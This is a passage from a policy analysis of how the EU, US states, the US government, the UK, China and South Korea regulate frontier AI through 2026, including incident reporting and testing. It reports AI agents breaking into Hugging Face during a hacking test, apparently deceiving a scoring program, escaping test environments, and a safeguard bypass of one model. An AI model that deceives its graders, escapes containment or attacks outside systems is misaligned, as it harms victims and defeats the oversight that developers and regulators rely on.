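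New York's law came to resemble California's after a year of changes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that lawmakers replaced a compute-based definition of large developers with a revenue-based one. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits outside audits and the whistleblower protection that California's law includes. IAPP reports that the original bill allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final maximums are a tenth of those, at $1 million and $3 million.

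New York's RAISE Act applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A model that a company builds and uses only in California would therefore not be covered. The Act's main innovation is a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write further rules, so it could tighten the requirements as models improve without waiting for legislators to amend the Act.

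### Which incidents companies have to report

The strictness of an incident-reporting rule depends as much on how the law defines an incident as on the deadline. New York's deadline is 72 hours, much shorter than California's 15 days. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call it a marked departure from the Californian law.

The EU's Code requires a developer to report the theft of a model's weights within five days of discovering it. California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it applies the same condition when a developer loses control of a model. California officials might therefore never receive a report of a theft that gives a foreign government a leading model.

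California also requires a report if a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it. This is probably the only reporting category that could cover the Hugging Face attack, in which nobody died and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The agents were taking a hacking test rather than one designed to provoke deception, and outside investigators concluded that the agents aimed to deceive the scoring program. OpenAI could argue that a scoring program is not a safety control.

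Anthropic's models mostly attacked outsiders without deceiving the company, so their break-ins fit the Californian definition less well. SB 53 clearly covers unreleased models but may not require reports of the main incidents they have caused so far. The categories in the AI Act's Code of Practice are broader, but they may not apply until a model is on the market.

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) describes SB 53 as a foundational but limited regime and examines whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. The think tank Brookings presents the argument that starting with disclosure builds evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. That is a good reason to collect reports of near misses, but SB 53 collects few.

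### Federal testing in the United States

No US federal statute requires a developer to have a model tested for dangerous abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tests models by agreement with their developers. The tests take place before release and focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). On 6 May 2026 NIST announced new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but CIO Dive reports that NIST later took the announcement down.

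President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, added a second voluntary process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
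3. The government and the developer choose which partners get early access, so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The first step does not cover biological or chemical risks, so a model that was good at virology but poor at hacking would be left to CAISI. The order also states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models on 3 August but did not disclose its contents, the measures used in testing or the start date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found in September that it was still unpublished. There is a case for keeping the test secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it or to hide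 capabilities during it. That does not justify hiding the rules for access and for choosing partners.

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reports that officials told companies the framework would not cover open-weight models for now. This is a serious gap, because testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. CAISI can still download and test such a model after release, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then attackers can download it too.

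On 29 September Trump signed a further voluntary accord with leaders of AI companies, including the heads of Anthropic, Google and Meta, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to study the audit reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Regular outside audits would go further than the laws of California and New York, but courts cannot enforce a moral obligation, and companies had already promised or started some of these measures.

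### The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump's order disclaimed any licensing requirement, his administration forced Anthropic to switch off two models it had just released. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the most detailed first-hand account, the company received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June. The directive required it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

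The order applied to people in America because US export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The letter did not explain the national security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that someone had shown the government a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular code base and fix its flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. If this is right, the bypass gave attackers almost no added capability. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published its evidence.

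By 27 June, more than 100 trusted organisations could use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained blocked, according to PC Format's *Kontrowersyjny Claude Mythos 5 wraca* (2026). The Commerce Department then lifted the export controls, and access to both models began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, notes that the department never explained the controls and that they followed a dispute in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The terms on which access returned fit Anthropic's explanation better. Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, reports that the company worked with regulators on its safeguards and added a new classifier to block attempts to write exploits. The classifier would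 be an odd remedy if the supply-chain dispute had been the only reason for the controls.

The government intervened again in late June. At its request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, and officials approved access one user at a time, according to 高. Jessica Ji, an analyst at CSET, told the same outlet that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security.

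The American system is therefore voluntary only as long as the government does not object. The US government can also act faster than the EU. The Commission must normally evaluate a model before it can order the provider to reduce a systemic risk, whereas the Commerce Department cut off access to two models in an afternoon. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls.

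Acting quickly would be valuable in a real emergency, but a developer cannot learn from an unexplained order which safeguards to improve. Europeans also lost access because of a decision in which no European authority took part. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases, provided that a statute grants that power and requires a transparent and fair process. Five Democratic senators later asked the White House to explain what criteria it uses to evaluate models and why it restricted Anthropic's.

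### The dispute over state laws

While tightening its own control over models, the administration also tried to weaken state AI laws. In an executive order of December 2025, it called for lawsuits against some of these laws and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that enforced them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress could override SB 53 and the RAISE Act, or a court could strike them down.

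AI companies disagree about what Congress should do. According to 高, OpenAI wants one federal standard to replace the states' rules. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposes that California, New York and Illinois first pass similar laws, which Congress could then adopt nationally. Anthropic opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong, and it wants mandatory testing and independent evaluation. Google prefers voluntary audits checked by an independent body that is backed by industry and supervised by the federal government.

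OpenAI has a reasonable point about duplication, since reporting one incident to two states on different deadlines makes no one safer, but the states have already partly dealt with this. According to the law firm Davis Polk, New York's new office can accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reports. SB 53 has a similar provision. A federal law that cancelled the state rules without replacing them would remove the main binding duties that American developers have to manage catastrophic risk. The voluntary framework would not be a substitute, because it covers only some models and a company can leave it.

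### Voluntary testing in the United Kingdom

The British government has more expertise in testing models than most governments, but no British law requires companies to submit to tests, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) relies on agreements with developers. It cannot demand a model's weights, delay a release or fine a company that refuses access.

Cooperation has nevertheless given AISI early access to important models. According to Anthropic, AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's release in June. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received access to Mythos 5 only in September. Developers also benefit, because AISI may find flaws that their own staff missed.

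The arrangement works less well when a company expects testing to find problems. A developer can decide how much time and access to give AISI, and a developer that has never cooperated loses no legal right by not taking part. AISI can test open-weight models without permission, but only after they are published.

UK ministers promised in July 2024 to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 they had not introduced a bill to do so. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, covers organisations such as data centres and IT service companies. It would better protect some victims of AI-assisted attacks, but it would not impose duties on companies simply for developing models. The government's code on the cyber security of AI is voluntary.

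A narrow law could keep most of the present system and give AISI a right of access when a company refuses. But developers might then share only what the law required. Ministers would have to decide whether a guaranteed minimum of access is worth more than AISI's valuable informal relationships with developers.

### China and South Korea

China's main binding rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, officials examine a major chatbot before it can launch, which is closer to licensing than anything in the EU, Britain or the United States.

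The assessment mostly concerns what the model writes. A technical document of February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, lists 31 risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy. Unlike the EU's Code, it sets pass marks. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of test questions and refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of forbidden questions.

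Fixed pass marks make it possible to compare providers, but a chatbot could pass every one of these tests and still be able to break into a network. The same document tells providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for those risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, discusses misuse for weapons and loss of control in more depth, but it is only guidance.

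The Interim Measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they do not cover models in testing or internal use. They also regulate services rather than weights, and do not require a company such as Moonshot AI to measure its model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. For other countries, the lack of this requirement may be the most important gap in China's rules, because criminals anywhere can use the published model and the developer's home government is best placed to check it first.

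Since November 2025, China has required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious network incidents within one hour, and most other network operators to report them within four. These rules would probably require the victim of a rogue agent to report the break-in, but unlike the Code's, they were not written to make the agent's developer explain it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model. Developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifetime, be able to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The maximum fine of about $20,000 would not influence a company that can afford to train such a system, so the duty to explain its safety work to officials may matter more. The government has also promised a grace period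 of at least a year before it imposes any fines.

### Why the regimes differ

Much of the difference comes from where the developers are. Most leading American laboratories are in California, so the state can regulate how they develop and use a model before anyone buys it. The EU mostly imports its advanced models, and its law depends on a company bringing a product to the European market. Its reliance on imports also makes large fines and a legal right of access more attractive, because the EU has few other ways to influence a company in San Francisco.

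Each government has also built on measures it already had in place or in draft. In the EU, Parliament and the Council added duties on general-purpose models to a proposed product-safety law. The United States had no AI statute to enforce but could apply export controls, so its strongest measure divided users by nationality rather than by the danger they posed. China already controlled online content and applied the same approach to chatbots.

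The state laws are weaker than their first drafts because of political resistance. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 dropped the earlier bill's requirement for a way to shut models down and its rigid testing rules, and extended the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days. New York kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the audit requirement. Both states' laws mainly require companies to describe what they do.

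A company that operates everywhere can meet most of these rules with one safety programme, because they all rely on the company's own assessment. Its best option is to combine the EU's list of risks, California's coverage of internal use and New York's deadline. But no government requires that combination, and a company that sells in only some of these places, or only publishes weights, can avoid much of it.

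### The Paris Call and the United Nations

International agreements could close some of these gaps. The most detailed recent attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The official lists of signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, and states that others can still join. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI, which is on the Canadian list.

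*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China's absence matters especially for open-weight models. The declaration acknowledges the danger of people removing a model's safeguards, but the developers of some of the strongest open-weight models have made no commitments under it.

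The firmest commitment is that developers will have a way to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Other promises leave much more room:

- Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- Signers will comply with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, which requires little in a country that has none.
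- They see value in sharing information about serious incidents and warning signs, and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The declaration is not legally binding. It contains no deadlines, common risk limits or penalties, and nobody is responsible for checking compliance. But it goes beyond the AI Act in one useful respect, because the warning signs it mentions would include near misses such as the messages that OpenAI's staff noticed in May. If the signers shared reports of near misses, another company might recognise the same problem in its own tests.

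Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, made a more ambitious proposal at a summit on AI safety in Barbados. On 23 November, he urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

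Guterres can propose a framework but cannot require any country to accept it. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it, and the United States and China can each veto a binding Security Council resolution. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do almost all the work.

The United States and China, the two countries missing from the Paris Call, agreed during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. A warning through that channel could help contain an escaped agent or stop one government from mistaking it for a deliberate attack by the other. But Trump said a few days later that he had not wanted to cooperate much because the United States was ahead.

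## Why lawmakers have turned to security

Lawmakers were already worried about AI-assisted attacks when they wrote the AI Act. Recital 110, which explains what they meant by systemic risk, mentions "offensive cyber capabilities", such as helping someone find and exploit software flaws. It also mentions weapons, interference with critical infrastructure and models that copy themselves. This list closely follows a code of conduct that the G7 adopted in October 2023, long before any model could break into a company's network on its own.

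Security was only part of lawmakers' concern. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists harms including major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also includes bias, disinformation, harm to privacy and events that set off a chain reaction affecting a whole city.

The Code narrowed the emphasis in July 2025 by making cyber offence one of four risks that signatories must always examine. Signatories must also consider discrimination and privacy, but need not go further if they find no systemic risk. The EU had therefore prioritised security a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

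### What has changed since the Code

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The US renames its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| July 2025 | The Code makes cyber offence one of four compulsory risks |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports the GTG-1002 spying campaign; the Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
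| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview |
| 7 July 2026 | The Commission presents its action plan on cybersecurity and AI |
| 16–21 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in; OpenAI says its agents were responsible |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its enforcement powers over model providers |
| 16 September 2026 | Commission President Ursula von der Leyen warns of AI-enabled hacking in her annual speech |
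| November 2026 | The Commission confirms an AI-assisted attack on its own services |

EU law has changed least. The Digital Omnibus left Article 55 unchanged, and the Commission's powers took effect on the date lawmakers set in 2024. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the July action plan would come with no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. California and New York have passed new laws that mainly concern catastrophic risks.

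The sums are modest. In its plan, the European Commission counts €200 million for AI-related cybersecurity research under two existing programmes until the current EU budget period ends in 2027. DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, allocated £66 million to the AI Security Institute (AISI) for 2025/26 alone, but described this as continued investment. In July, the Commission announced 38 extra posts for the AI Office, but these were a proposal that depended on the EU's 2027 budget, as Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

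Under the plan, the Commission also wants to set up a European evaluation capacity in 2027, because most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are to build a platform where operators of power grids and other critical services can try out defensive AI on simulated networks. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, judged that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and attempts to negotiate early access to American models.

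Official speech has changed most. Heise online's *Resilience 2.0* reports that in September 2025 von der Leyen called European AI "crucial for our independence". A year later she said Europe did not need to develop the most advanced models to benefit from them. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also warned of far more serious hacking with the help of such models, and of increasing risks from AI that improves itself. The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) lists a commitment to invite the main AI developers to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace the frontier", that is, to control how fast models advance.

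So there has been a turn, but in the EU it has affected priorities and rhetoric much more than legal duties.

### Stronger models and public incidents

The Commission says it has turned to security because models have become more dangerous. Its plan cites AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided has been doubling in months rather than years. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* notes that a major vulnerability can cost more than €1 million on the grey market, while a model needs only computing power to find one. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises gives the same reason and singles out Mythos.

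The order of events in 2026 supports this explanation. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a committee of the European Parliament debated the cyber risks of such models on 6 May, and the Commission presented its plan two months later. But the models' greater ability cannot explain why the British and American governments renamed their institutes in 2025. It also cannot explain recital 110, which lawmakers based on abilities they expected models to gain.

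The Hugging Face break-in influenced how the Commission used its new powers, but it cannot have prompted the Commission's plan, which was presented nine days before the break-in became public. Officials asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents and publicly mentioned the possibility of a recall. Von der Leyen referred to agents escaping from their test environments. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology companies, told Soares it was "an uncomfortable coincidence" that the break-in came just before the Commission could impose fines.

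An earlier incident, the GTG-1002 campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, had much less effect. The Commission did not respond by proposing stricter rules for model providers. One likely reason is that outsiders doubted parts of Anthropic's account and could not check it. In the later incident, Hugging Face itself confirmed the intrusion and OpenAI admitted responsibility.

The Commission has since been attacked too. Arghire (2026), in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*, reports that the Commission took some services offline to contain the attack and had no evidence of a data breach. The attack came after all the policy changes described above, so it did not cause them, but it may make officials more willing to pay for defences.

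### National security and technological independence

The two renamings came more than a year before the Hugging Face attack and at least ten months before Mythos, so they fit better with the view that governments had begun to treat AI as a matter of national security. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office.

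The new names make the change look larger than it was. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, in a statement recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, so loss of control remained part of the institute's work. In the United States, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's article for Americans for Responsible Innovation, includes the view that the American institute's core mission continued under a new name. The clearest difference is that the British institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

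This explanation fits the EU less well, because national security is mainly the responsibility of member states and the AI Act does not cover military uses. The Commission instead argues for technological independence. Its plan describes advanced AI as a "critical strategic asset" and estimates that Europe needs hundreds of billions of euros, mostly from private investors, to build its own. The argument was easy to understand because the United States had cut off access to Anthropic models in June and restored it less than a week before the Commission presented the plan. The wish for independence explains why the Commission wants European models and guaranteed access to American ones, but it does not explain the duties in Article 55, which lawmakers had agreed on in 2023.

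### Surviving rules and a short list of companies

Part of the turn to security may have been unintended. Lawmakers postponed the rules on high-risk uses but kept the duties on model providers, so security now makes up a larger share of the law in force. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attribute the postponement to late technical standards and slow national authorities. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, told Soares and Jahangir that the Commission had "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate".

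Both accounts could be true. Whatever the industry's influence, Article 55 was easier to keep on schedule, because providers already had the Code and the Commission did not have to wait for 27 national authorities. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, five months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so alarm about that model cannot have caused it. Lawmakers also strengthened some rules unrelated to cyber attacks. The same regulation bans "nudification" apps and allows more companies to use sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

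Another explanation is that a few large providers are easier to supervise than the thousands of companies that use their models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the providers of the most capable models. This was a recommendation, but negotiators used similar reasoning in 2023 when they imposed extra duties on those providers. Easier supervision helps explain why the Commission focused on OpenAI and Anthropic, but it cannot explain why interest grew in 2026, because the advantage already existed.

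The evidence therefore suggests that the changes had different causes. Concern about national security best explains the new names in 2025, and Mythos best explains the Commission's plan. The summer's incidents explain the Commission's harsher tone since then. The parts of the Act in force lean towards security because of the postponement, and would have done so even if no agent had escaped.

### Whether security displaces rights

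A recruitment system that wrongly rejects women or disabled people harms them now, and they may never find out why. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for such systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The same date applies to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which requires some organisations to examine how a high-risk system could affect people before using it. Uuk reports that the Commission is still consulting on a template for the assessment. These rules especially matter to workers, because the Act's high-risk uses include systems that allocate tasks or monitor performance.

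Critics can also point out that the list of risks has shrunk. Recital 110 lists discrimination and harms to privacy as well as cyber attacks. Of these three, the Code requires every assessment to cover only cyber attacks, and the British institute has dropped bias from its work altogether. If public money, expert staff and political attention all go to the risks on the shorter list, officials will gather less evidence about the other harms, which may make them seem less important than they are.

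The European Commission can reply that it has not abandoned rights. In August it named threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that providers must address. Authorities began enforcing the bans on social scoring and harmful manipulation on the same day that the Commission's powers over models took effect. Data-protection and equality laws already apply to employers that use AI. Security can also protect rights, since the hacktivist in Anthropic's misuse report used Claude to steal records of people's political opinions.

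These replies are correct, but none of them gives a rejected job applicant the protection that the postponed rules would have given. An employer's system can comply with every ban and still be badly tested. The critics are right that protection has been delayed, but there is little evidence that security work caused the delay. National authorities, not the AI Office's safety staff, will supervise most recruitment systems, and moving those staff to other work would not have produced the missing standards. In July the AI Office had 38 people in its safety team and 34 in its regulation and compliance team, so safety does not appear to have taken over. The claim of displacement is stronger in Britain, where ministers themselves announced the change of focus.

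### Company influence and trade policy

Von der Leyen justified her call to slow down self-improving models by saying that the chief executives of the most advanced companies had asked for it. Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, objected that von der Leyen had copied the "pace the frontier" rhetoric of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "almost wholesale". A company that warns about its own model also advertises how powerful the model is. If governments invite only the largest developers to discuss the speed of progress, those developers can argue for limits that preserve their lead.

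Officials no longer have to rely on companies' own claims about cyber attacks. AISI has tested the models on its own networks, and Hugging Face and the Wikimedia Foundation themselves found agents on their systems. According to Bertuzzi, American security agencies said in June that Mythos had found exploitable flaws in highly sensitive government computers within hours. Claims about models that improve themselves are harder to check because companies hold most of the evidence. The open letter proposes giving the EU the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their use of computing power.

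Duties on providers do not obviously favour large firms. Article 55 applies mainly to developers that can pay for enormous training runs, and the open letter argues that enforcing it would benefit European companies. Talks about pacing pose a greater risk to competition, because smaller developers could be bound by limits they had no part in setting. The Commission could reduce that risk by inviting smaller developers to the talks and publishing what the companies propose.

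Official testers may also be too close to the companies they test. When the British government announced the new name, it also announced a partnership with Anthropic to use AI for economic growth. Khlaaf, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could clear models for military use before they were ready. She called for evaluations insulated from industry partnerships. AISI's record is partly reassuring, since it has published unflattering results about every major developer's safeguards. But it depends on those developers for access before release, and Bertuzzi reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with it because it has no regulatory power.

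The best documentary evidence for the suspicion that security serves trade policy comes from the United States. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick on Transforming the U.S* directs the renamed institute to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to secure American dominance of international AI standards. The institute's work includes looking for hidden flaws and foreign influence in rivals' models, which obviously benefits American developers commercially.

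Europe has economic motives too, since the Commission uses the same security concerns to argue for investment in European AI. But a commercial motive does not make a test result wrong. The American institute tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together with AISI, which gives other governments more reason to trust the result. The EU also could not easily gain a trade advantage through strict enforcement. After the Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under another law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Such threats give the Commission more reason to delay a justified fine on an American AI company than to impose an unjustified one.

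### Alternatives to duties on providers

Many members of the European Parliament who debated Mythos in May were as concerned about weak software as about the model. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch liberal, said most of the risk came from "legacy software", old programs that organisations still depend on. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish social democrat, wanted the Cyber Resilience Act to take effect before December 2027, when most of it starts to apply, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

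Unlike controlling models, fixing a software flaw stops every attacker from using it, including one with an open-weight model from a developer that the EU cannot reach. One method is to write programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent whole classes of common errors. The Commission also plans to match volunteer open-source projects with sponsors that can offer skilled staff or AI tools. It cites an industry estimate that about 80 per cent of the code collections examined in critical industries contained a serious vulnerability.

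But the Commission acknowledges that AI currently finds flaws faster than it helps people repair them. It plans a competition to build an AI system that assists with the whole repair process. Even if that succeeds, a hospital may be unable to replace a scanner whose old software no longer receives updates. Better software would also do little to protect people from a biological weapon.

Liability would make a company pay for the harm its model causes, and so give it a reason to prevent that harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for injury, damage to private property or lost personal data without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Companies cannot claim under it, so it would not have helped Hugging Face. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier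 to prove in cases involving AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

A wider right to sue would help most when the source of the harm is clear, as it was after OpenAI identified its agents. It would help much less after a ransomware attack, because the victim would have to find out which model the criminals had used and show that better safeguards would have stopped them. A very large attack could also cause more damage than the provider could pay for.

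Some rules for people who use models already exist. All EU member states must treat breaking into a computer as a crime, whether or not the attacker uses AI. These laws punish criminals whom the police can identify, but do little against a foreign intelligence service. Rules for honest businesses could be more useful. For instance, a duty to limit what their AI agents can open, send or pay for would reduce the damage from prompt injection. Lawmakers have instead slightly loosened the requirements on businesses. Under the Digital Omnibus, companies that use AI must take measures to help their staff learn about it, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it sufficiently.

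None of these alternatives makes provider duties unnecessary. Only the provider can test a model before release, protect the weights and watch for misuse across all its customers' accounts. For cyber offence, these duties mostly give defenders more time, which helps only if they use it to repair their systems. This is a strong reason to spend more on securing old and open-source software, since €200 million will cover only a small part of the work. Loss of control is different, because an agent that misbehaves in a laboratory may harm outsiders before anyone else knows the model exists. Software repairs could block some of its routes out, and a court could order compensation later, but only the developer can isolate the agent before it starts.
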